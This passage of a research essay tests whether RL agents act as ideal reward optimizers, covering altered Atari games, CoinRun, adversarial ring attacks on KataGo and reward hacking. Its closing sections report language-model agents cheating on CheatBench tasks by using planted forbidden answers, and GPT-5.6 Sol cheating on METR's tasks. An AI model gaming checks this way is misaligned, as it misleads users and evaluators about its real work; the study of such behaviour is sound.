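| Boxing: player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
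| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The drop in Pong is the best understood. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height roughly matches the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues found in 2024 that trained agents rely on the paddle to judge where the ball is. In the altered version, the ball is as visible as before and the opponent is, if anything, weaker, but DQN and PPO go from winning by 18 or 19 points to losing by 15. Maps of the screen areas that influence the network don't reveal the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that tracks the ball.

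In Freeway, stopped cars make crossing the road trivial. An agent that had learned to wait for each car to pass might wait forever, which would explain DQN's score of 0, but Blüml and colleagues didn't test this. In Kangaroo, part of the drop comes from the change itself, because removing the enemies also removes the points for punching them. People still scored 2,431 points without the enemies, so an agent that scores 0 is missing rewards that are still available.

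Several features of the study exaggerate the contrast with people. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them. People always played the altered version last, after more practice, and could adapt during their 15 minutes on it, while the agents' weights were frozen. The sample instructions also tell the player what has changed. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, though. In a version of River Raid that limited when players could shoot, people's average score rose from 2,407 to 13,223, while PPO's fell from 16,186 to 933.

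The measure of change also favours whoever starts low:

change = [(altered − random in altered game) − (original − random in original game)] / |original − random in original game|

In Pong, this gives −85% for PPO and +55% for people. But people gained only three points and still lost by 12, not much better than PPO, which lost by 15.

Some agents scored higher when the flying enemies in Star Gunner stood still. DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, although PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. Changing the input can also help. PPO agents that saw only the objects in the game, without the background, still won altered Pong by 12 points, and their scores fell little or not at all when the boxer turned red. But they scored 0 in Freeway with stopped cars, so removing the background didn't help when the objects behaved differently.

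### What thousands of levels recover

If agents rely on details of their training environment, an obvious remedy is to vary those details. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues tested this with CoinRun, a platform game that later became part of Procgen. The player starts at the far left of a generated level and must dodge obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, the only reward. The researchers trained PPO agents on different numbers of levels, for 256 million steps each, and tested them on new levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five seeds.

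| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks are almost perfect on those levels but fail on a third of new ones. The larger network needs about 4,000 training levels to nearly close this gap, while the smaller one still has a slight gap at 16,000. Results are similar in the other Procgen games, some of which need as many as 10,000 levels. In a game of random mazes, a gap of more than five points remained even with 32,000 levels.

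Training on more varied levels doesn't close the whole gap to optimal behaviour. With unlimited training levels, the small network solved 90% of both new and training levels, so its remaining errors weren't caused by unfamiliar levels. In a harder version, CoinRun-Platforms, agents trained on unlimited levels averaged about 16 points per level after 2 billion steps and about 20 after 6 billion, when they still made occasional mistakes.

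Training on varied levels can also help an agent learn in the first place. In CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, but rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The researchers attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, which lets skills from one level carry over to another. In each of eight Procgen games, they also found one difficult level on which PPO still averaged 0 after 200 million steps.

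When more levels are not available, other changes to training help. With 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved results on new levels by penalizing large weights, covering parts of the screen with coloured rectangles, and normalizing the network's activations. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, or raising the entropy bonus, helped more than any of these. One plausible reason is that random actions take the agent into situations it would otherwise never practise.

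These results don't show that the agent has learned to seek the coin. In CoinRun, the coin is at the far right of every level, including the test levels, so an agent that runs right and dodges obstacles would score just as well as one that looks for the coin. Blüml and colleagues cite 2022 work by di Langosco and colleagues as evidence that generated levels don't prevent this kind of mistake. CoinRun-Platforms scatters its coins at random, so running right is not enough there. Varied training therefore protects against a misleading cue only if the cue varies during training.

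### A different game, or a gap in the same one?

One could object that an altered game is a different problem with its own optimal policy. PPO's 18 points in Pong leave it at most 3 points short of optimal, and its score against a motionless opponent doesn't change that. Nothing in training indicated that the opponent's paddle would stop being a useful guide. In the corridor, the agent that follows the colour is optimal even though changing the colour can make it fail.

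Optimal behaviour is defined for a particular environment, so failing after the environment changes may not count as suboptimal. This objection is strongest for changes to the rules or the appearance. The optimal policy for ordinary Breakout, for example, doesn't specify what to do when the ball is red. The objection is much weaker for CoinRun, because the designers set the whole range of levels as the problem and the 100 training levels are just a sample. The 33% failure rate on new levels is therefore an ordinary suboptimality gap that doesn't show up in the training score.

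Even in an unaltered game, a policy can have a gap of zero and still choose badly in some states, because its expected return depends only on the states it reaches. If its single-action gap is zero in all of those, it is optimal from the start of the game, whatever it would do in the rest. A single-action gap of zero in every state is a stronger property, which Q-learning's convergence proof guarantees when the values are stored in a table. The Chinese checkers agent lacked this property, and it chose worse over all positions than in those its own play could reach.

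Altered games only indirectly test whether an agent acts optimally in every state, because they change the problem as well as the states. A cleaner test would keep the rules and start the agent in states that other players have reached. The BRIDGE tables would make this easy, because they contain enough information to compute the best action in every state. Researchers could count how often agents that solved an environment choose a suboptimal action in the states they normally avoid.

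How widely an agent must perform well for us to model it as an ideal optimizer depends on what we want to predict. Good performance in the situations it usually encounters is enough to predict that it will keep scoring close to the maximum in the game where it trained, but not how it will respond to an opponent who steers it into unfamiliar positions.

The power-seeking theorems concern the best action in a given state. If an agent gets its first chance to avoid shutdown after training, applying the theorems means assuming that it will choose well in a state it has never practised. Cohen's argument requires a stronger assumption, that his agent can work out how an unfamiliar situation produces reward and then act well in it.

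Krakovna and Kramár's argument about learned goals also depends on agents remaining competent in new situations. An agent that had learned to run right in CoinRun would still dodge obstacles skilfully if someone moved the coin, whereas the Pong agents lose their skill. Both failures can lower the score, so researchers also have to look at the agent's behaviour to tell them apart.

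## How superhuman game players are beaten

Losing to legal moves in the ordinary game is stronger evidence that an agent plays suboptimally than failing at a modified Atari game, which is arguably a new problem the agent never had a chance to learn. An optimal policy for a two-player game has to cope with every opponent, including one that has studied the policy. Go programs are a hard test for attackers because they are far stronger than any person in normal play.

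### Best responses

A rock-paper-scissors player who picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25 points per round. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half of the rounds and loses a quarter. Most tests would miss this weakness, because the player breaks even against a copy of itself, a perfect opponent, and an attacker who has only tried rock.

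Go has no draws when White's compensation includes the usual half-point, so under perfect play one colour always wins. If the players take each colour equally often, nobody can win more than half of the games against a perfect player. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that wins 97% of its games averages 0.94 per game. The program it beats has an exploitability of at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

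### An opponent trained against a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) achieved such a win rate against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Their attacker, like KataGo, combined a neural network with tree search. Its training started from random weights.

Unlike in self-play, the attacker trained against a KataGo network that did not change in response, and it learned only from its own moves, since the goal was to beat KataGo and not to copy it. When the attacker's search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it took the reply from KataGo's network. The first opponent was an early version of KataGo without search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

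The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against the latest KataGo network playing without search. Training it took 20 days on one V100 graphics card, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, stones that human players would agree to remove still count, and they can keep the area around them from counting as the opponent's territory. KataGo passed too early, with such stones still on the board, and the attacker then passed and won. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when one more pass would make it lose by 86.

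The early-passing attack seems to exploit a quirk of the rules, and it was easy to stop. It no longer worked when KataGo ran 32 simulations per move. The attacker also lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a hand-written rule against early passing.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo. The new attacker found a different weakness, which also works without the patch:

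| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 simulations per move. With 4,096, KataGo is already much stronger than the best professionals, and with 10 million it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, and it had a novice rank after more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS. It beats KataGo but would lose to the professionals KataGo beats.

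### A ring of stones

In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as at least one empty point, called a liberty, lies next to it. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and its surrounding stones join up in a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the ring's liberties and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

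In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The attacker set up the inner group on move 20 and began to surround the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that the team's Go expert said even someone with a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

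David Wu, KataGo's main developer, offered an explanation in a comment on the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, such a network could learn to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel round and include the same liberties again, so a ring with five liberties might appear to have ten or fifteen.

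Wu was more than 70% confident that this is roughly right. The misjudgement disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the inner group remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues also made it disappear by changing one or two stones in ways that barely affected the score or the best moves. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. A network that misjudges them therefore loses almost nothing in self-play.

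More search helps KataGo if it looks far enough ahead to see the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But when they trained the attacker longer, against KataGo with more search, it learned to set up captures further in advance. The capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win when KataGo used 10 million simulations, compared with 6.4 moves in games with less search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

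### Other programs and human players

The attacker trained only on KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs with superhuman settings. These win rates are low, but even top professionals almost never win such games.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, and beat it again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have repeated the attack against several programs, including the closed-source Chinese program FineArt.

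*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes its title from these wins. One commenter objected that a computer had found the strategy, using 7–14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. Exploitability doesn't depend on who found the strategy. KataGo remains superhuman against opponents who play normally, but a person can learn a strategy that beats it.

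### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. Each time, they froze the defended program and trained a new attacker against it. Their results, together with those against earlier KataGo networks, are in the table. The last column compares the cost of training the attacker with that of training the program it beat. (Wang and colleagues put the figure in the first row at 14%.)

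| Network and defence | Attack | Attacker's wins, by the network's simulations per move | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, none | Ring | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| May 2023, 5 months of ring positions | Ring | 47% at 4,096 | 13% |
| December 2023, 1 year of ring positions | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| December 2023, 1 year of ring positions | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
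| May 2024, 1.4 years of ring positions | Ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer, none | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began the first defence by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings, a share they later raised to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new network with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the new network. Its win rate against the old network fell from 97% to 56%, which suggests that it had switched to a variant of the attack.

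In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for nothing. KataGo would then need to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that move. KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as part of its input, so it has the information needed to avoid the mistake. More search makes this attack much less effective.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo usually learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games when it used some search. But the ninth attacker won 42% of games against the final program running 65,536 simulations. The defence also weakened KataGo's play: at 4,096 simulations each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the defended one.

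For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's idea that convolution causes the problem. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board in a single layer. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations. It lost 78% of its games against a ring attack, so convolution cannot be the only cause. They suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. The transformer had only 563 days of training, far less than its attacker, so the result gives little indication of how much training an attacker would need to beat a well-trained one.

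*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines transformer layers with convolutional ones and reports that this reduced the average probability of falling to the fixed ring attacker from 70% to 24%. A new attacker trained against this network might do better, as happened with the other defences. KataGo has since released transformer networks. According to *Transformers are here* by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, they misread fewer complicated fights. That is a gain in ordinary strength, which did not remove the weakness in earlier networks.

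### Hidden cards

A Go program can be perfect even if it always plays the same move in a given position, but this is often not true in games with hidden information. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips at the end of a poker hand. The agent has a winning hand half the time and a losing one otherwise, and its opponent doesn't know which. The agent can bet 10 chips, and the opponent can then call or fold. If the agent doesn't bet, the players show their cards. The agent always bets its winning hands, but it must decide how often to bluff with its losing ones.

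| Share of losing hands that the agent bluffs | Best response to a bet | Opponent's average gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Fold | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | Either | 2.5 | 0 |
| 100% | Call | 5 | 2.5 |

If the agent always bluffs, half of its bets are bluffs, and an opponent who calls wins 20 chips half the time and loses 10 otherwise, for an average gain of 5. If it never bluffs, the opponent folds to every bet and collects the pot of 10 in the other half of the hands. A DQN agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value would make the same choice every time, so it would be exploitable by 2.5 chips either way. PPO learns probabilities and can represent the 50% bluff, but self-play may not settle on it because each player's best choice depends on what the other currently does.

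To find the best response, the opponent has to know how often the agent bets with each hidden hand and work out from this how likely a bluff is. In small games, a computer can do this for every situation and calculate the exploitability exactly, but full-size poker has too many situations. Lisý and Bowling (2017) instead used search to find lower bounds on the exploitability of programs in some poker variants. Their method, local best response, estimates the probabilities of the hidden hands from the program's known policy, then picks the best immediate action by assuming simple play afterwards. The result is a lower bound because a cleverer opponent could win more. Wang and colleagues note that the method relies on rules of thumb specific to poker, so it doesn't transfer to Go.

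Timbers and colleagues replaced such rules with ISMCTS-BR, a method that uses search and deep RL to learn a best response to a given agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) groups it with the KataGo attack as a compute-intensive way to measure exploitability. Against a copy of AlphaZero that played Go, the learned opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero used no search and 65% when it used 800 simulations. Wang and colleagues estimate that this AlphaZero played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

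Other training methods are designed to produce play that no opponent can exploit. Programs using one of them, counterfactual regret minimization, have beaten professional poker players, and a related approach based on regularization has been applied to the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying such methods on Go but did not test them.

### Contradictions in chess evaluations

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found mistakes in Leela Chess Zero without having to beat it or use a solver. They looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value and compared Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. For example, rotating the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and no player can castle, and neither does playing the only legal move. If the two evaluations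 differ widely, at least one is wrong.

Leela used 400 simulations per evaluation. The table gives the share of tests in which the two evaluations differed by more than each amount.

| Change to the position | Tests | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
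| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but they can matter in games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed a mating attack.

Increasing the search eightfold, to 3,200 simulations, reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, or 31–47% per doubling. Each doubling cut the strong network's mistakes in four-piece endgames by about 65%, although the two tests count different things. The first row of the table comes from randomly generated positions that masters would rarely reach. When Fluri and colleagues searched for bad cases with a genetic algorithm instead of at random, they found up to nine times as many.

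These checks can prove that an evaluation is wrong, but passing them doesn't show that it is right. For most of a ring game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%, so comparing the estimates before and after its recommended moves would probably reveal no inconsistency until it was too late to save the game.

### Are people any safer?

People have weaknesses too, but we don't know how exploitable the best human players are, because nobody can freeze a champion and train against the copy for millions of games. The KataGo attacks do not work on people, though. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if there is no point in a game where a player of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better. None of the defended programs meets this standard, since an amateur can stop the ring attack by capturing the small group inside. A person who had lost a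 ring once would probably also watch for it next time, while KataGo's weights stay the same between games.

A more serious reply is that self-play isn't guaranteed to produce good moves in positions it doesn't visit. This explains the ring attack well, because KataGo had little practice with rings and little to gain from judging them correctly. It also fits the reinforcement view, on which agents become competent in the situations they train on. But idealized forms of self-play converge to play that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers expected strong programs to come close. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that in games like Go, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as skill increases. The ring attack creates such a cycle, and it includes one of the strongest programs in the world.

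Someone who assumes KataGo plays optimally will predict its results against professionals almost perfectly, but will be wrong about most of its games against a novice-level program trained to exploit it. An optimal policy has zero exploitability by definition, so the assumption fails when an opponent has a reason to look for KataGo's weaknesses.

More computing power makes KataGo less vulnerable to some of these attacks. The gift attack and one of the ring variants almost stop working when it searches more. A comment on the post *Beyond the Board* suggests that the newer attacks delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee, and deeper search should help with that. Defence also seemed to increase the computation needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues guessed from their curves that reaching a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network might take about 10,000 V100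 GPU-days, almost 40% of the computation used to train the network itself.

The attacker that won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network had taken 3,378 days of compute to train. Tseng and colleagues trained it for only about 300 more days, and it then won 75% against the May 2024 network, which had been training on rings for more than a year. Even with 65,536 simulations, KataGo lost more than half of its games against this attacker.

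### When would a hole be closed?

The defended programs in the first two experiments beat every known attack and then lost to new attackers, so beating known attacks does not show that a program is robust. Tseng and colleagues propose a better measure, which is the least computing power needed to train an opponent that beats the program while using no more search per move. For a win rate of 50%, this can never exceed the computing power used to train the program itself, since a copy of the program wins half of its games. For a program with no easily exploited weakness, the two amounts would be close, meaning that the only way to beat it is to train a player about as good. The successful attacks on KataGo's defended networks took between 5% and 26% of the computing power used to train those networks. These figures are upper bounds, because a better method might need less.

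A convincing test would freeze the defended program and train many attackers against it, some from random weights and some from earlier attacks, each with a training budget up to the program's own. It would also measure how much the defence had weakened the program's ordinary play. If the new attackers won only by other means, the defence would have fixed the original weakness but left the program exploitable. Researchers can also match an attacker against weaker players, as Wang and colleagues did. If it beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, it has found a weakness in KataGo rather than learned to play better Go.

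Even if many attackers failed to beat an agent, some doubt would remain about whether it can be beaten, as the rock player's example shows. Ahmad and colleagues could remove that doubt in miniature Chinese checkers by playing their agent against every possible sequence of replies. The transformer program misjudges rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, but even those are far too large for such a check.

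## Do agents far from the optimum still find unintended sources of reward?

Agents that miss distant rewards or lose to trained opponents fall well short of maximizing reward. But agents also engage in reward hacking, earning reward in ways their designers never intended. This is the strongest evidence that asking what would maximize the reward still helps predict behaviour. How much it shows depends on whether agents find these rewards because they are close to the optimum or because the rewards are easy to reach.

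### The boat that never finished

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats round a course but earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent averaged 20% more points than human players.

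In a post on badly specified rewards, DeepMind (2020) says that the points for hitting targets "changed the optimal policy" to going in circles. OpenAI claims only that the agent scored more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. This proves that a normal race is not optimal, but it doesn't prove that circling the lagoon is. Suppose each target is worth 100 points and the agent hits three on each six-second lap of the lagoon, earning 50 points per second. If another loop had five targets and took eight seconds, it would earn 62.5 points per second, and the lagoon agent would be 20% short of that. OpenAI doesn't report a search for better loops. Human scores are little help, since most people try to finish the race.

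Toromanoff and colleagues found similar loops in agents that were far from the best known scores. In Bank Heist, an Atari game, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent spent its games collecting the same bonus repeatedly and never reached a good score. Agents also got stuck in loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. Toromanoff and colleagues call these policies suboptimal, although clipped rewards may partly explain them. An agent that repeats a rewarding loop may therefore not have found the best one.

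### Nine flawed rewards

The boat is a single example, so it can't show whether reward hacking becomes more common as agents improve. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment, and in the Atari game River Raid. In each, they trained agents on a flawed "proxy" reward, then scored them on a "true" reward that represented what the designers wanted. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the number of network parameters, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

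| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward falls? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
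| Epidemic | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| River Raid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Under the third traffic reward, the agent's behaviour shifted as networks got larger. The agent controls a car joining a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge, which briefly slowed the cars already there, while larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and never merge.

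An invented example shows how stopping can raise the proxy, average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway at 30 metres per second, and merging slows all of them, and the agent's car, to an average of 27. If the agent stops instead, the average is (19 × 30 + 0)/20 = 28.5. But the person in the stopped car never arrives, so the average journey time rises.

In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept the number of patients in intensive care and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant restricting people before there were visible signs of infection. The proxy didn't include the political cost of doing so. In the diabetes simulation, the true reward worsened gradually, as larger networks used more insulin to reduce risk, which made treatment more expensive.

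Pan and colleagues call the sudden shifts phase transitions. Beyond a certain network size, the proxy reward rises quickly and the true reward drops, so the agent would seem to have suddenly improved to someone who only watched the proxy. Comparing the two rewards early in training wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either, because they were positively correlated in most cases where hacking later appeared.

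*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* supports the optimality view in one important respect, because stronger agents moved towards what the reward favoured even where this was not what the designers wanted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites this result to argue that rewards will become harder to specify correctly as policies become more capable.

However, Pan and colleagues only compared the agents with one another and never computed the best possible proxy reward, so it is unknown how far from the optimum each shift occurred. In two further tests, giving a traffic agent finer control of its acceleration and an epidemic agent more infection tests lowered their true reward without noticeably raising their proxy reward. The agents' behaviour changed while their gap on the proxy reward stayed about the same.

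One proxy that caused no harm in Pan and colleagues' River Raid experiments rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so their ordinary game score also rose. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level, where it survives without doing anything. Pan and colleagues don't link this to the larger networks. With the other River Raid proxy, the true reward fell when agents trained for longer. The table records no fall, probably because it reflects only network size.

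### A million points from a bug

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found an even larger flaw with a simpler method, an evolution strategy, which doesn't compute gradients. It makes 798 slightly altered copies of a network, lets each play one game, averages the 50 that score best and repeats the process from that average. They trained three networks on each of eight Atari games.

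In Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms, one network finished the first level and then jumped around apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, the game didn't move on to the second level, and the score climbed to nearly a million points before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why this happens.

| Q\*bert run | Average score over 30 games |
|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 |
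| Second | 16,673 |
| Third | 5,137 |

Even the best network scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, so the other eight account for nearly all of its average of 263,242 points. That average is about 11% of the 2.4 million record that Toromanoff and colleagues list for Q\*bert, though the record was set under a different time limit. Three runs with a related evolution strategy averaged between 4,300 and 12,775 points and apparently never found the bug.

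The same method was poor at ordinary tasks. In Seaquest, its networks dived to the bottom, fired left and right and ran out of oxygen, never learning to surface. They averaged at most 2,850 points, against about 42,000 for the human player usually used as the Atari reference. It would be hard to predict either this failure or the million-point bug the method found in another game from the optimal policy alone, because an optimal Seaquest player would surface and most runs missed the bug.

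### Language-model agents

Language models that use tools now face many tasks in which a program checks the result. They often already know a lot about how such checks work, so they don't have to find a flaw by random play.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine agents built on current models cheat in ten categories of work, including mathematical research, protein design, creative writing and board games. Most tasks make clear that the user expects independent work, but contain a planted clue that leads to forbidden help, such as a reference answer. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to use that help, not if it only notices the clue. The sycophancy category instead measures how far an agent shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinion.

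Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. They also varied widely between task categories. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work task but in only 2% of board games, and even Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical tasks.

These rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in everyday use. In several categories, honest work can't pass the check. For example, the protein checker accepts only the planted sequences, and the writing checker gives its top mark only to text that nearly copies the reference. The rates for these tasks mostly show what agents do after honest attempts fail.

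This makes the tasks a useful test of the idealized-optimizer model. If the checker's verdict were the reward, using the planted answer would be the only optimal behaviour. Four agents did so in every writing task, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3 never did. An agent that cared only about the verdict would also ignore a reminder to work honestly, because the reminder doesn't change the checker. Phan and colleagues tried two such reminders, with the following average rates:

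| Reminder | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 46% | 75% | 37% |
| "Solve the problem yourself" | 4% | 16% | 80% | 22% |
| "Don't cheat!" | 3% | 13% | 59% | 17% |

One sentence of instruction removed most of GPT-6 Astra's cheating. This may fit the optimality view, since training may also have rewarded these models for following explicit instructions, which would make stopping optimal for the reward they actually had. If so, that view can predict behaviour only for someone who knows the training reward, and outsiders usually don't.

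The link between capability and cheating is also less clear than in the simulations. Phan and colleagues report that two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the clues and cheated less often, even after finding one. Averaging the reported cheating rates over four kinds of task gives about 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 56% for GPT-5 and 61% for GPT-6 Astra. A newer model can also cheat much less. Without the sycophancy category, Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 about 11%. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that the agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

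Cheating can also make an agent's ability hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test includes over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

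| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks, so the model must have cheated in every attempt at those tasks.

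The first and last rows resemble the true and proxy rewards in the simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol is much closer to a perfect score when judged by the checker than when judged by the tasks METR meant to set. An agent's gap from optimal behaviour depends on the reward used to measure it, and can be very different for the intended and the flawed reward.

### Why a large gap doesn't rule out reward hacking

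The suboptimality gap measures how much reward an agent misses, not which rewards it finds. In the ten-step corridor, ten right moves earn 10 and a wrong move ends the episode with 1. Suppose the designers have made two mistakes. A wrong move at the second step pays 3 instead of 1. And if the agent waits ten times at the end of the corridor before leaving, a faulty counter pays 1,000. Random play, with two choices at every step, gives the following results:

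| Behaviour | Found by random play | Return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong move at the second step | 1 in 4 episodes | 3 | 997 |
| Ten right moves, then leaving | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| Ten right moves, then ten waits | about 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0 |

An agent that settles on the first behaviour exploits a flaw while missing 99.7% of the available reward, and an agent that does what the designers wanted has a smaller gap. We therefore can't use the gap to determine which of the two is gaming its reward. An agent with a large gap may still hack its reward, though it won't necessarily find the largest flaw.

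An agent that scores poorly in a game can still find unintended sources of reward. Pan and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on a learned estimate of the score in games including Montezuma's Revenge. When the estimate stayed fixed, the agents eventually achieved high estimated scores but low actual scores.

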